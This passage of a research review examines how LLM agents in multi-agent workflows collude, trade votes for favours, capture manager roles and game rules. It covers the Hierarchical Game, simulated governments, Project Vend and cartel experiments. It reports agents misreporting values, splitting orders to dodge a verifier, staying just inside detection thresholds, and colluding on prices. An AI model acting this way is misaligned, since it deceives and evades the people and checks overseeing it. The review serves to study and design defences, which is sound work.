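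The theorem shows that an agent can gain by voting falsely, but not that agents will find such a vote or use it. The experiments on majorities and debates don't test this, because the agents had no ranking of outcomes to misreport. In the nearest evidence from Huang and colleagues, which concerns reports rather than votes, an agent that could gain by misleading its partner about the value of locations on a map misreported 72 of 128 values. A company can remove much of the incentive to vote falsely by giving all its voting agents the same goal, but this is harder when the agents represent different departments or principals, or when they elect their own manager.

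### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Mixing models should make errors less alike. If the three judges in the first example shared a quarter of their draws instead of half, their majority would err 4.6% of the time instead of 6.4%. But adding a much less accurate judge can cancel that gain. A panel of two judges that err 10% of the time and one that errs 30% of the time also errs 6.4% of the time, even if all three are independent. Pitre and colleagues ran both mixed and single-model teams, but on different questions, so their results can't show which is better. Two models from different developers may still make the same mistakes, so a company could measure error consistency on its own past orders before choosing a panel.

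Voting before discussion protects the first votes from social influence, but not from errors the models already share. In the debates, the models first answered independently, and stopping there would have lowered accuracy on every set except ethics. A compromise is to accept a unanimous first vote and discuss only split votes. Groups that agreed at once were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for those that needed more rounds, though part of this gap must be because groups agree sooner on easier questions. The ethics results favour keeping the first vote on questions of judgement.

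Both Huang and colleagues and Pitre and colleagues recommend preserving minority views, but neither tested doing so. Recording dissent may not be enough. In all ten runs of the battery experiment, at least a fifth of the judgments called the story fake, and the summary agent still got six verdicts wrong. A stronger rule would require the decision-maker to answer the minority's evidence or send the case to an employee. Sending every split would create a lot of work for employees, because about three quarters of the debates went past the first round. Pitre and colleagues built a model that predicts premature agreement from changes in answers and confidence, which could help select the cases to send. It classified 66% of debates correctly, while never giving a warning would have been correct for 56%, so it would still miss many.

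Experiments directly support two other changes. Removing the clinician's label eliminated the deference errors, at least for that patient. Giving agents access to relevant documents cut the failure rate on the two linked-fact sets from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the team from three to seven agents made no significant difference. This suggests that the purchasing company should give its verifiers access to the supplier register before paying for more verifiers.

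## Manager agents that trade favours and keep power

The purchasing company's manager agent sets budgets, scores the other agents' work and settles their disputes. These powers let it enforce the company's rules, but they also give the other agents a reason to please it and give it favours to offer in return. Capture occurs when a supervisor starts serving those it supervises, or itself, instead of its principal.

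### What an honest report has to pay

Economists usually trace the theory of capture in organisations to *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper published in a journal the following year. It describes a principal, a supervisor and a worker. In one example, the worker makes parts, an engineer inspects a sample and reports the faulty ones, and the owner sees only that the parts have arrived.

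If the engineer earns a fixed wage and all payments are open, the engineer gains nothing by lying, and the owner learns everything the engineer learns for the price of the wage. If secret payments are possible, the worker and the engineer can hide faults and split the money the worker would have lost had they been reported. The reports then contain no information, and the owner would do better without an engineer. In less extreme cases, where the owner can later observe something related to quality, the engineer can still be of some use.

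Tirole expects most of these hidden payments to be favours instead of money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly. Foremen there mostly sided with their employees, and their superiors struggled to learn from them what was happening in the workshops.

A simplified version of the model gives a price for honesty. Suppose a damaging report costs the worker $S$ points, so the worker gains by giving up anything less than $S$ to prevent it. If a favour that costs the worker $S$ is worth $kS$ to the supervisor, then an honest report must earn the supervisor

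$$w \geq kS.$$

With $S = 30$ and $k = 0.8$, that is 24 points. A supervisor on a fixed wage earns nothing extra for the report, so it gains more by taking the favour.

The factor $k$ is usually below 1 because secret deals are hard to enforce, but it needn't be constant. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) links the cost of these deals to the supervisor's dislike of risk and finds that this cost changes with the stakes. Among AI agents, $k$ could exceed 1, because a worker loses almost nothing by giving away its vote, which may be worth a lot to a manager that needs votes to keep its job.

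The formula creates two problems for the purchasing company. If the company doubles the penalty for bad work to 60 points, it must also double the manager's reward to 48, because the worker now has more to lose from an honest report. A manager that earns 24 points for every damaging report also gains by inventing faults, or by threatening to invent them unless the worker does it a favour. So the company should give the reward only for evidence that the manager can't fake, such as a log kept by the payment software.

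A worker can also pay the supervisor not to look at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) finds that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. A supervisor that can earn 24 points by glancing at a log has little reason to agree not to look.

Language models don't earn wages, so the theory applies to them only if scores, budgets or votes change what they do.

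### A game with an elected manager

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested this with what they call the Hierarchical Game. Five agents play 20 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and chooses how many of them, $c_i$, to put into a shared pot. The software multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so agent $i$ earns

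$$\pi_i = (20 - c_i) + \frac{1.6\sum_j c_j}{5}.$$

If everyone contributes everything, each agent earns 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But each token returns only 0.32 to the agent that contributed it, so an agent that keeps all 20 earns 13.6 more than if it had contributed them, at the expense of the others.

One agent is the manager. It sees what each agent gave, while the others see only the total. In each round it can spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards, and each token takes 3 from another agent or gives it 3. The spending comes out of the manager's own earnings, which are

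$$\hat{\pi}_M = \pi_M - \sum_i p_i - \sum_i r_i + s,$$

where $p_i$ and $r_i$ are the tokens it spends on punishing and rewarding agent $i$, and $s$ is its salary. The salary is 5 in some runs, 0 in most and −3 in others, where the job costs money.

With these numbers, a manager can enforce contributions. Spending 5 tokens takes 15 from a free rider, which is more than the 13.6 it gained by free riding. At 5 tokens each, a manager can deter two complete free riders per round but not three. The manager also benefits if a punished free rider then contributes all its tokens, because it earns 6.4 more per round and recovers the 5 it spent in one round.

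The agents elect a manager every five rounds. The current manager defends its record, and all candidates make speeches and can send private messages offering deals. The candidate with the most votes wins, and the current manager may stand again and vote for itself.

The researchers ran the game in June 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. All six were well behind the best models available by then, and GPT-4o was two years old.

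### How much the manager helped

Seyedin and colleagues report that cooperation among Grok agents rose from 16% to 100% when a manager could punish them. But in this comparison only the groups with a manager could send messages, so it doesn't isolate the manager's effect. A separate experiment that allowed messages without a manager changes how this result should be interpreted. Each group in this table consists of copies of a single model.

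| | No messages, no manager | Messages, no manager | Messages and manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 16% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 62% | 56–76% |

Most of the gain came from letting the agents message each other. The manager added at most 5 percentage points for Grok, and its effect on Qwen could be positive or negative. Even the larger differences are uncertain, because the researchers ran at most five trials per condition and published no measure of variation. Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment without messages or a manager, but 55.5% in another with the same settings.

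Mixed groups offer a fairer test because their agents could exchange messages with or without a manager. With an elected manager, all six mixes of five models cooperated 99–100% of the time. Without one, the five mixes that included Qwen cooperated only 80.5–90% of the time, while the mix without Qwen stayed at 99.5%. So a manager probably helps when a group contains an agent that tends to free-ride.

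These rates count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so they hide a case where the manager did harm. Without a manager, four Claude agents and one Qwen agent contributed an average of 19.5 tokens each. When Qwen became the permanent manager of four Claude agents, the average contribution fell to 10.0, although the cooperation rate rose from 99.5% to 100%. The management layer therefore fails a close approximation of the counterfactual test, since the group had the same models and the same ability to send messages in both cases.

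Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a weak manager can't ruin good workers' performance or inspire them to do better, but comparison with groups that had no manager suggests that a weak manager can hold good workers back. Each condition had only two trials, however, and Claude groups often settled near either 10 or 20 tokens, so a single early suggestion to give 10 may have caused the difference.

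### Deals for votes

A salary of 5 tokens per round adds up to 25 over a five-round term. The manager needs three of the five votes to be sure of winning, and it can cast one itself. If it promises to spend 4 tokens rewarding each of two other agents, they each receive 12, and the manager spends 8 tokens and keeps 17 of its salary. Without a salary, it would spend 8 tokens to win a job that pays nothing. Based on these payoffs, deals should be more common when the job is paid.

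The researchers counted private messages that offered a deal, per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round).

| Model | No salary | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

The paper says in different places that the salary led three, four or five models to start making deals. The rates support three: Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Claude and Qwen were already making deals. Grok's rate amounts to only about seven messages in five full trials.

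Some "deals" were not corrupt. In one published example, a Claude agent promised to reward cooperation if elected, which is an ordinary campaign promise. In another, a Qwen agent offered to contribute 10 tokens if its partner did too, without mentioning votes. No human checked the categories. Groups of Claude agents made many deals and also earned the most, and Seyedin and colleagues admit that governance is hard to distinguish from corruption in such cases.

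Agents also fulfilled only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from promise to outcome. Voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%. In Tirole's model, broken promises lower $k$. If the supervisor in the earlier example expected the worker to cheat 39% of the time, the favour would be worth about 15 points instead of 24, and a smaller reward would keep the supervisor honest. But more reliable models might also keep more of their corrupt promises.

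A company could turn off private messages. In the experiment without managers, groups with only public messages cooperated 92% of the time on average, the same as groups with both kinds. Groups with only private messages averaged 70%.

### Secret punishments and safe seats

Normally, every agent saw whom the manager had punished and why. In the anonymous condition, a punished agent saw only that it had lost tokens, and the others saw nothing. The researchers counted a gap of more than 5 tokens or 25% between what an agent announced and what it gave as deception. Under anonymous punishment, the deception rate rose from 0% to 2.0% for Claude, to 2.4% for GPT-4o and to 4.3% for Grok. Qwen deceived in about 21% of cases in both conditions.

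These increases are small enough to be noise. They also don't show that agents lie when nobody is watching, because the manager could still see every contribution. The agents were just no longer told why they were punished. An agent that doesn't know why it lost tokens can't learn which behaviour to change, and one that never sees others punished may expect to escape punishment itself. For the purchasing company, the larger risk of secret punishment is that no worker could notice the manager sparing the agents it favours.

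Elections rarely replaced the manager. Groups whose agents all ran the same model never did so in 27 elections. Mixed groups did so in 4 of 48 (8.3%), and each time the job passed between Claude and Grok. Seyedin and colleagues infer that leadership changes only in mixed groups, but four changes are too few to support that. If the four had fallen at random among the 75 elections, all of them would have landed in mixed groups about 16% of the time.

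The paper attributes the lack of turnover to challengers splitting the opposition, but that can't fully explain it. If all five agents voted for themselves, the software would break the tie at random, and the manager would keep its job only a fifth of the time. Usually at least one other agent must have voted for the manager. With two votes, the manager beats three challengers that have one each.

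It's also unclear whether re-election was a failure. Replacing a manager with a copy of itself would probably change little, and the mixed groups already cooperated almost all the time, so the voters had little reason to be dissatisfied. A better test would be to install a manager that punishes agents at random and see whether the others vote it out.

### Simulated governments

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) runs larger simulations in which agents play government institutions, such as a treasury or a parliament, under one of three structures. The "communist" structure has 21 agents and concentrates power in a small executive. The "socialist" one has 23, with an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a planning commission. The "federal" one has 28, with separate branches, an audit office and independent regulators. The labels are shorthand for these designs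 and aren't meant to describe real countries.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the transcripts in segments and scored each for abuse of power, private benefit, concealment and harm. The researchers counted three outcomes per run:

- Governance failure means that at least one segment contained corruption, with a weighted score of at least 3 out of 5 and at least 70% confidence.
- Core corruption means that at least one such segment fell into one of eight categories, including bribery, theft and favouritism.
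- Severe core corruption also requires a severity of at least 4 out of 5.

The cells below give the percentage of runs with each of these three outcomes, in that order. Each cell covers ten runs, except for GPT-5-mini, whose cells cover eight, ten and twelve.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88 / 75 / 50 | 30 / 30 / 10 | 75 / 42 / 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 / 10 / 10 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 80 / 60 / 40 |
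| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100 / 70 / 60 | 70 / 50 / 30 | 90 / 60 / 50 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100 / 90 / 70 | 100 / 80 / 80 | 90 / 70 / 70 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 / 100 / 80 | 100 / 80 / 50 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

In S P and Kumaraguru's table, excluding Qwen3.5-4B, which failed every run, the average rate of core corruption ranges from 23% to 93% across models, but only from 48% to 69% across structures. This doesn't support their conclusion that structure matters more than the choice of model, as long as the model isn't so corrupt that every run fails. Structure does matter more in some narrower comparisons, such as the one between GPT-5-mini and Claude.

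The worst structure differed even between those two models. GPT-5-mini did worst under the communist structure and Claude under the federal one, which has the most institutions for oversight. The socialist structure had the lowest core corruption for four of the six models, but it isn't clear why, because the structures differ in their agents, goals and economies as well as their oversight. Many of the differences could also be due to chance, since each combination of model and structure was run only ten times. For example, Claude's 40% failure rate under the communist structure has a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 74%.

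Under the socialist structure, the 9B model had less core corruption than the smaller 4B model. Claude and GPT-5-mini, which are more capable than either, had less still. The researchers also suggest that sufficiently capable models overwhelm any structure, but these results don't support that.

The counting method probably inflates all the rates, because a single flagged segment makes the whole run count as a failure. If the 28,112 segments came from the 180 runs in the table, the average run had 156 segments. If the judge wrongly flagged one clean segment in 200, about 54% of clean runs would count as failures. When the researchers checked the judge against people on 200 segments, 18% of its flags were wrong, and longer runs are more likely to contain at least one such error. The researchers still call the rates slightly conservative, because the judge also missed 26% of the segments that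 people considered corrupt.

Some flagged passages don't describe an agent's behaviour. One published example is about fuel smugglers who bribe transport officers, so an agency that reports such a bribe could get its government counted as corrupt. The study also has no runs without a governance structure, so it can't show how much corruption any structure introduced. No published rates support its claim that light safeguards sometimes help.

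### A chief executive for a vending business

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a supervising agent in a real but very small business. An agent called Claudius ran vending machines in Anthropic's offices. It lost money in an earlier phase, partly because it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and received reports from Claudius. Claudius also needed Seymour Cash's approval for financial decisions.

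Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. Yet the chief executive denied over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. These increases may have cancelled out much of the gain, since a 20% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2 while a full refund costs $10. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of refunds or discounts, so the net effect is unknown.

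The business started making money, but the company thinks this may have been despite the chief executive. The project had also switched to newer models and given Claudius better tools, such as a record of what it paid for each item. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer.

Claudius had no favour to offer, so this isn't capture in Tirole's sense. Anthropic blames the models' training to be helpful, which made them act like a friend of the customer instead of a business. Both agents ran on the same model, so the supervisor shared the weakness it was supposed to correct. When an employee proposed setting a price in advance for onions in January, neither agent objected, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging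 messages about "eternal transcendence", which couldn't have happened with one agent. Anthropic eventually fixed this with stricter prompts.

The supervisor's position was also insecure. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, an employee convinced Claudius that a whole department had voted for one option, and Claudius eventually announced that a human colleague, Mihir, had become the actual chief executive. The people running the project had to restore the supervising agent to its role. Even an honest supervisor cannot fix this weakness if a worker can be wrong about who its supervisor is.

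### Who oversees the overseer

The obvious response to an unreliable manager is to add another agent that checks it. Suppose an auditor agent reviews 10% of the manager's decisions and fines the manager 100 points if it has hidden a report. The expected fine for hiding a report is 10 points, so the manager now needs a reward of only 14 points to report honestly, instead of 24. With a fine of 240 points, it wouldn't need any reward.

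But the auditor can also take favours. If the auditor reports a hidden fault, the manager loses 100 points and the worker loses 30, so together they would give up as much as 130 to prevent it. With $k = 0.8$, the auditor's reward for an honest report has to be at least $0.8 \times 130 = 104$. A third overseer would face even larger offers. The company gives these rewards only when someone hides a report and an auditor finds out, so the average reward could still be small. However, every new agent also needs an overseer, and the chain has to end with a person or system that gains nothing from the agents' favours.

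A penalty may also have little effect on the agent that receives it. In Cahyono's experiments on agents that approved each other's work, two of three models still mostly colluded after being given a penalty and an explanation. Developers can also copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost, so a sanctioned agent may return with a clean record (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*).

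Separating roles gives each agent less to trade. The purchasing company's manager can reward a friendly verifier because it sets budgets, assigns jobs and settles disputes. If it only settled disputes, and ordinary software set the budgets, a verifier would gain much less by doing it a favour. The Hierarchical Game could have tested this, since it defines managers that can only punish or only reward, but none of its twelve experiments varied those powers. Separation also adds handoffs, and it helps little if the separate agents make the same errors, as Claudius and its chief executive did.

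Rotation breaks up long relationships. Tirole argues that such relationships make secret deals easier to enforce, and that this helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Idowu and colleagues mention a milder danger, in which regulators gradually adopt the views of the industry they oversee. For agents, rotation has to cover memory too, because a new manager that reads its predecessor's notes inherits the old arrangements. In Cahyono's experiments, newcomers often learned to collude from an experienced partner while collusion was still rewarded.

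Predictable rotation can even encourage favours, because a manager has a reason to be lenient with a worker who will be the next manager. This resembles the revolving door between regulators and industry. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows that the promise of a future job can work better than a bribe, because everyone can see that the firm rewards lenient regulators. Drawing the next manager at random would make such promises less reliable, but each new manager would still have to learn the job. In the Hierarchical Game, changing the manager every round instead of keeping a permanent one lowered the earnings of Qwen groups by about 8% and raised those of GPT-4o groups by about 9%.

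An outside auditor has no history with the agents and may know things they don't, like the employee who knew the law on onions. Idowu and colleagues describe advisers who attend meetings on construction contracts only to watch for side deals. An auditor that rereads a random 5% of a manager's decisions has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 20 favours. Recognising it is harder, because an approval in return for a vote looks the same as any other approval. The auditor would have to compare many decisions, for instance to see whether the manager approves late orders more often for agents that voted for it. If the manager chooses the auditor or supplies the records, the audit may have the problem it was meant to solve.

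In Project Vend, the chain of supervision ended with people, who controlled the software and could restore the chief executive after the mistaken election. This makes sense because the agents have little to offer people, but people can't read everything. If they had reviewed each of the 900 or more requests for leniency, the chief executive would have had little purpose. The company can reduce the reviewing by giving the manager fewer decisions to make. Tirole predicts that organisations will do this by replacing supervisors' discretion with impersonal rules. One example is the procedure that helped Claudius more than its supervisor did. Favours don't influence a fixed rule, although agents may find ways to exploit it.

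## Sanctions, queues and incentives that agents turn to their own use

Agents can't sway a fixed rule with favours, but they can adapt to it. Suppose the purchasing company's software sends every order above €5,000 to the verifier. The ordering worker earns points for completed requests, and orders that skip the verifier go out sooner. Before the rule, the worker did best by placing one €12,000 order for forty monitors. Now it does best by splitting the purchase into three €4,000 orders, none of which goes to the verifier.

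The company could add a rule against splitting orders to the worker's instructions. The rule leaves the points unchanged, so it works only if the model follows instructions even when breaking them would score higher. An enforced prohibition also lowers the score for splitting, so it can work on a model that only maximises its score.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose splitting an order gains the worker 12 points, and software detects 25% of splits. With a fine of $F$ points, splitting gains $12 - 0.25F$ on average, so the fine deters only if it exceeds $12/0.25$, or 48 points. In general, a fine has to exceed the gain divided by the probability of detection:

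$$F > \frac{g}{p}.$$

A fine of 40 takes 10 points from the worker on average, which still leaves a gain of 2. If the worker finds a way to split orders that the software detects only 10% of the time, the fine has to exceed 120 to deter splitting. At the original detection rate, taking back the 12 points whenever the software detects a split would lower the threshold from 48 to 36.

The formula assumes that the agent has enough points to lose. A worker with 20 points can't cover a fine of 48, so the company would need a deposit in advance. Cahyono mentions an earlier experiment in which agents colluded less when they would lose a deposit if caught.

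A flat fine also gives an agent that breaks a rule no reason to limit the violation. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) takes this point from economist Joseph Harrington's model of price cartels. In that model, fixed fines alone don't change the price a cartel sets, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it.

### Two firms that divide a market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) provides the strongest evidence that enforcement can work. Its agents ran two firms in a repeated Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Both firms could make the same two products. The first product cost one firm $40 a unit to make and the second cost it $50, while the other firm's costs were reversed. The agents couldn't exchange messages, but they saw the results of earlier rounds.

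The published costs and profits fit a market in which each product sells for $100 minus 50 cents for each unit of it sold. If each firm chooses its most profitable quantities given the other's, it sells about 47 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about $63, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If the firms instead divide the market, each selling 60 units of the product it makes more cheaply and none of the other, the price rises to $70 and each firm earns $1,800 a round, or $356 more.

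The researchers compared three conditions. In one, the agents had no governance. In another, their prompts contained a written ban on collusion and on dividing the market. In the third, software enforced a governance graph, a public file that lists the statuses a firm can have, the permitted moves between them and the consequences. It works like this:

1. A program called the Oracle checks the firms' output for four signs of collusion: sudden changes in the same direction, nearly identical output for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product.
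2. If the signs cross fixed thresholds, the Oracle opens a case.
3. Another program, the Controller, changes the firm's status, but only along a route in the file. A warning costs nothing. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a suspension stops production for several rounds.
4. Both firms receive a notice of each firm's status and advice on how to recover. Rounds without signs of collusion earn credits that reduce fines.
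5. The Controller records every step in a log that allows additions but no edits.

For a firm that earns $1,800 from dividing the market, the lowest fine is $630. By the formula above, that fine deters the firm only if the chance of being fined exceeds 56%. At the highest fine rate, a 20% chance is enough.

Each condition had 90 runs, which paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and each other. The researchers graded each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms specialised and dominated products compared with the competitive benchmark.

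| | No governance | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Grade 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Grade 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Combined profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average grade in all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall, but the average for two GPT-5 Mini firms rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The ban may have failed partly because it contradicted itself. It told firms not to specialise but also told them to choose the quantities that maximised their own profit.

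The software acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the threat of a fine was rarely enough. Enforcement seems to have worked more by repeated correction than by deterrence. The notices may also have contributed, since through them firms received an instruction to diversify every round, while the written ban never changed. A fourth condition with notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the notices from that of the fines.

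Enforcement also began in the first rounds, before the firms had settled into a pattern. The early start may have made it more effective than the penalties in Cahyono's experiments, which began after collusion had formed.

### What the detector has to get right

The Oracle's task is unusually easy because it observes every quantity, nobody can falsify the figures, and there are only two firms. It still needs measures that distinguish collusion from ordinary business, and that part of the design is weaker.

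Specialising makes sense for a firm that can make one product more cheaply than its rival. Suppose each firm sells 80 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. The price is $60, below the competitive benchmark of $63, and each firm earns $1,600, more than it would at the competitive benchmark. Customers and firms are both better off, because nobody makes the expensive units. The study would still grade this run as severe collusion, and the firms would receive notices to diversify.

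The profits suggest that many of the ungoverned firms weren't running an effective cartel. Under the competitive benchmark, the two firms would together earn about $2,889 a round. One published notice dates from round 25, so that run lasted at least 25 rounds. If every run did, firms without governance earned at most 11% more than the benchmark, while dividing the market perfectly would have earned them 25% more. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the firms earned less than the benchmark. The published results don't include prices, so they can't show whether enforcement helped customers.

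To tell specialisation from collusion, *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) looks at how a firm responds when a rival enters its market. It defines collusion as the enforcement of an arrangement among the agents. A firm that floods the market to punish the newcomer is protecting an arrangement, while one that carries on as before may just have lower costs.

Agents can also learn to stay just inside a threshold. The graph lets a firm recover its standing once a standard index of market concentration falls to 0.65. With two firms, one can then hold 77% of a product's sales, compared with 64% under the competitive benchmark. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds. Their test couldn't easily reveal such gaming, because they graded the runs on the same two measures that the Oracle used to detect violations.

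Reading the agents' reasoning is unlikely to solve the problem. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that agents running on DeepSeek-R1 tended to collude on prices even when prompted not to. The researchers could also steer the agents towards collusion or competition without another model detecting the difference in their written reasoning. They propose testing agents' behaviour in simulated markets before deployment.

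Garra's experiment measures prices directly, using two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents that set prices for competing products. Its price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. With a prompt that had produced high prices, the index was 0.57 without regulation, 0.24 with a warning in the prompt and 0.08 with damages. The damages grew with each firm's accumulated overcharge, and the agents saw their reduced profits but not the formula. Each condition had only seven runs, but the conditions rank in the same order as in the Cournot study.

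These damages don't require anyone to be caught. Each round, the software charged every firm its expected fine, which was the overcharge multiplied by a probability of detection. But this requires the regulator to know the competitive price, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. Adding a third seller that set random prices near the competitive level reduced prices even further without any detection, though it also took customers from the other two.

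Agents may not collude even without governance. Huang and colleagues had three agents sell identical goods for ten rounds, and prices rose or stayed high in only 4 of 15 runs. In three of those four, the prompts had given the sellers a patient, long-term personality. A company that fines sellers in such a market could easily punish innocent price changes more often than collusion.

### A place in the queue as a favour

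Agents can also exploit rules that contain no penalties. Huang and colleagues gave three agents, A, B and C, the same two-stage job on a shared processor. The first stage took six hours and the second took four. The first 20 hours of computing cost $30 each, and later hours cost $150. Each agent started with $180, just enough for a first stage at the low price, and earned $500 for completing that stage. A second stage at the high price cost $600, which no agent could afford.

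The agents queued in alphabetical order. After finishing a stage, an agent went to the back and could use a "guarantee" to move one other agent to the front. In four of six trials, A used its guarantee to move C ahead of B. C moved A to the front in return, also in four trials, and in one message described the exchange as solidifying "a powerful alliance". B was already next in line when A finished, so the fact that A never used its guarantee on B doesn't show hostility.

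The table shows typical results with a free guarantee and with one that cost $80. The first row and B's results follow from the rules, since the researchers didn't run the queue without guarantees.

| Guarantee | Cheap stages in order | Finished both stages | Finished one | Finished none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | Nobody | A, B, C | Nobody |
| Free | A, C, A, C | A, C | Nobody | B |
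| $80 | A, C, A | A | C | B |

Huang and colleagues say the fee led to fewer monopolisation failures, but they don't publish the number of failures for each fee. The fee did break up the alliance, because once A had finished both stages, it had no reason to pay to move C forward again. But B was still locked out, because it needed six cheap hours and only four remained. C's second stage would have fitted exactly into those four hours, but C couldn't run it because B was ahead of it in the queue.

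Whether the guarantee introduced a failure depends on what the company wants. Without it, all three agents would have finished their first stage, but none would have completed the job. With a free guarantee, two completed the job, the most that 20 cheap hours allow. The alliance helped if the company needs completed jobs, but if the agents work for different customers, B's customer has a good reason to complain.

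The fee addressed only the favours, but the queue was also badly designed. It started three jobs when there was time for only two, and it let an agent that couldn't run hold up another that could. If the queue scheduled whole jobs and assigned the two places by lot, just as many jobs would finish and agents would have no favours to trade.

### Rewards that pull agents away from their work

A reward for staying busy can lead agents to do work outside their roles. In another of the 15 scenarios, a picker agent fetched items from warehouse shelves and a packer agent shipped them. Agents earned 10 points for each completed operation and lost 0.1 for each idle second. The packer was faster, so it often had nothing to pack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the packer started picking items itself in 9 of 10 runs, in four of them from the start. With GPT-4o-mini, it always kept to its role, and in one example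 its score fell to −18.8 while it waited.

Huang and colleagues blame the idling penalty, but they didn't run the task without it. Picking also earned 10 points, so the reward alone might have led the packer to pick. They also didn't measure how many items the agents shipped. Only one agent could pick at a time, so the packer may have taken the picker's place instead of adding to its work. But the instructions contained no rule about roles beyond the agents' names, and people would probably thank a human packer who helped a slow colleague.

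The same incentive would do clear harm in the purchasing workflow. If the verifier loses points while it waits for orders, it could start drafting orders and approving them itself, and the company would lose the check it added the verifier to provide. The company could avoid this by not penalising the verifier for waiting when there's nothing to verify, and by denying it access to the order form.

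Rewards can also lead agents to leave necessary work undone. Huang and colleagues gave three agents five rounds to divide up a project with three steps, each of which needed a different agent. When one step earned 5 points and the other two earned 1 point each for the same amount of time, all three runs failed. The agents knew that the project would fail if any step remained unclaimed, but they kept leaving the 1-point steps to each other. An orchestrator could assign the steps, or the company could offer equal rewards for equal time.

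In the scenario about shared capacity, the penalty itself made the problem worse. Five agents shared 20 units of computing, and each could request between 2 and 8. If the requests added up to more than 20, the software multiplied each of them by

$$\left(\frac{20}{\text{total requested}}\right)^2.$$

The allocation formula was supposed to discourage large requests by handing out less than the full capacity when the agents' total requests exceeded it. But an agent always gets the most by requesting 8 units, whatever the others do. If five agents share 20 units and four of them request 4 each, the fifth gets 5.6 by requesting 8, while the others get 2.8 each. If all five request 8, each gets 2 and half the capacity is wasted. Sharing the capacity in proportion to requests would have given them 4 each. Prompts that put staying within the limit first reduced the waste but didn't eliminate it.

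A cap on each agent's request prevents this, but agents may treat the cap as a target. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) enforced a cap of 30 units and looked at agents that needed fewer. When the prompt revealed the cap, requests for exactly 30 rose from 0 to 7 out of 256 among agents that maximised their own payoff, and from 2 to 16 among agents that maximised everyone's welfare. Adding a short instruction to the prompt to request only what the task needed brought both figures to zero.

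### Can good rules replace good agents?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that the safety of multi-agent systems is a problem of institutional design. They say designers should treat agents as black boxes that respond to incentives, and write rules that make compliance the agents' best option. One public set of rules is easier to inspect and correct than the inner workings of many models. Huang and colleagues similarly conclude that warnings in prompts are often not enough and that systems need enforced constraints.

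The obvious objection is that rules have gaps, and that what happens in a gap depends on the agents. This can be added to the fine calculation. Let $d$ be the number of points an agent will give up to follow a rule that nobody enforces. The agent then obeys if

$$pF + d > g.$$

If a violation gains an agent 12 points, is detected 25% of the time and carries a fine of 40, the expected fine is 10 points, so the agent's disposition to comply has to outweigh the remaining 2. If the software can't detect the violation at all, that disposition has to outweigh all 12. Models don't literally trade obedience for points at a fixed rate, but the formula shows what each side of the argument relies on.

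Abdullah X's main experiment provides evidence for both. An agent held a confidential file that it could send to an outside specialist only with approval or after authorised removal of the sensitive content. An internal specialist could do the work safely, but usually for a lower payoff. Each condition had 384 runs across four models.

| Governance | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
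| Short written rule | 27 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Software that checks the file's current label | 22 |
| Software that checks the file's original restriction | 0 |

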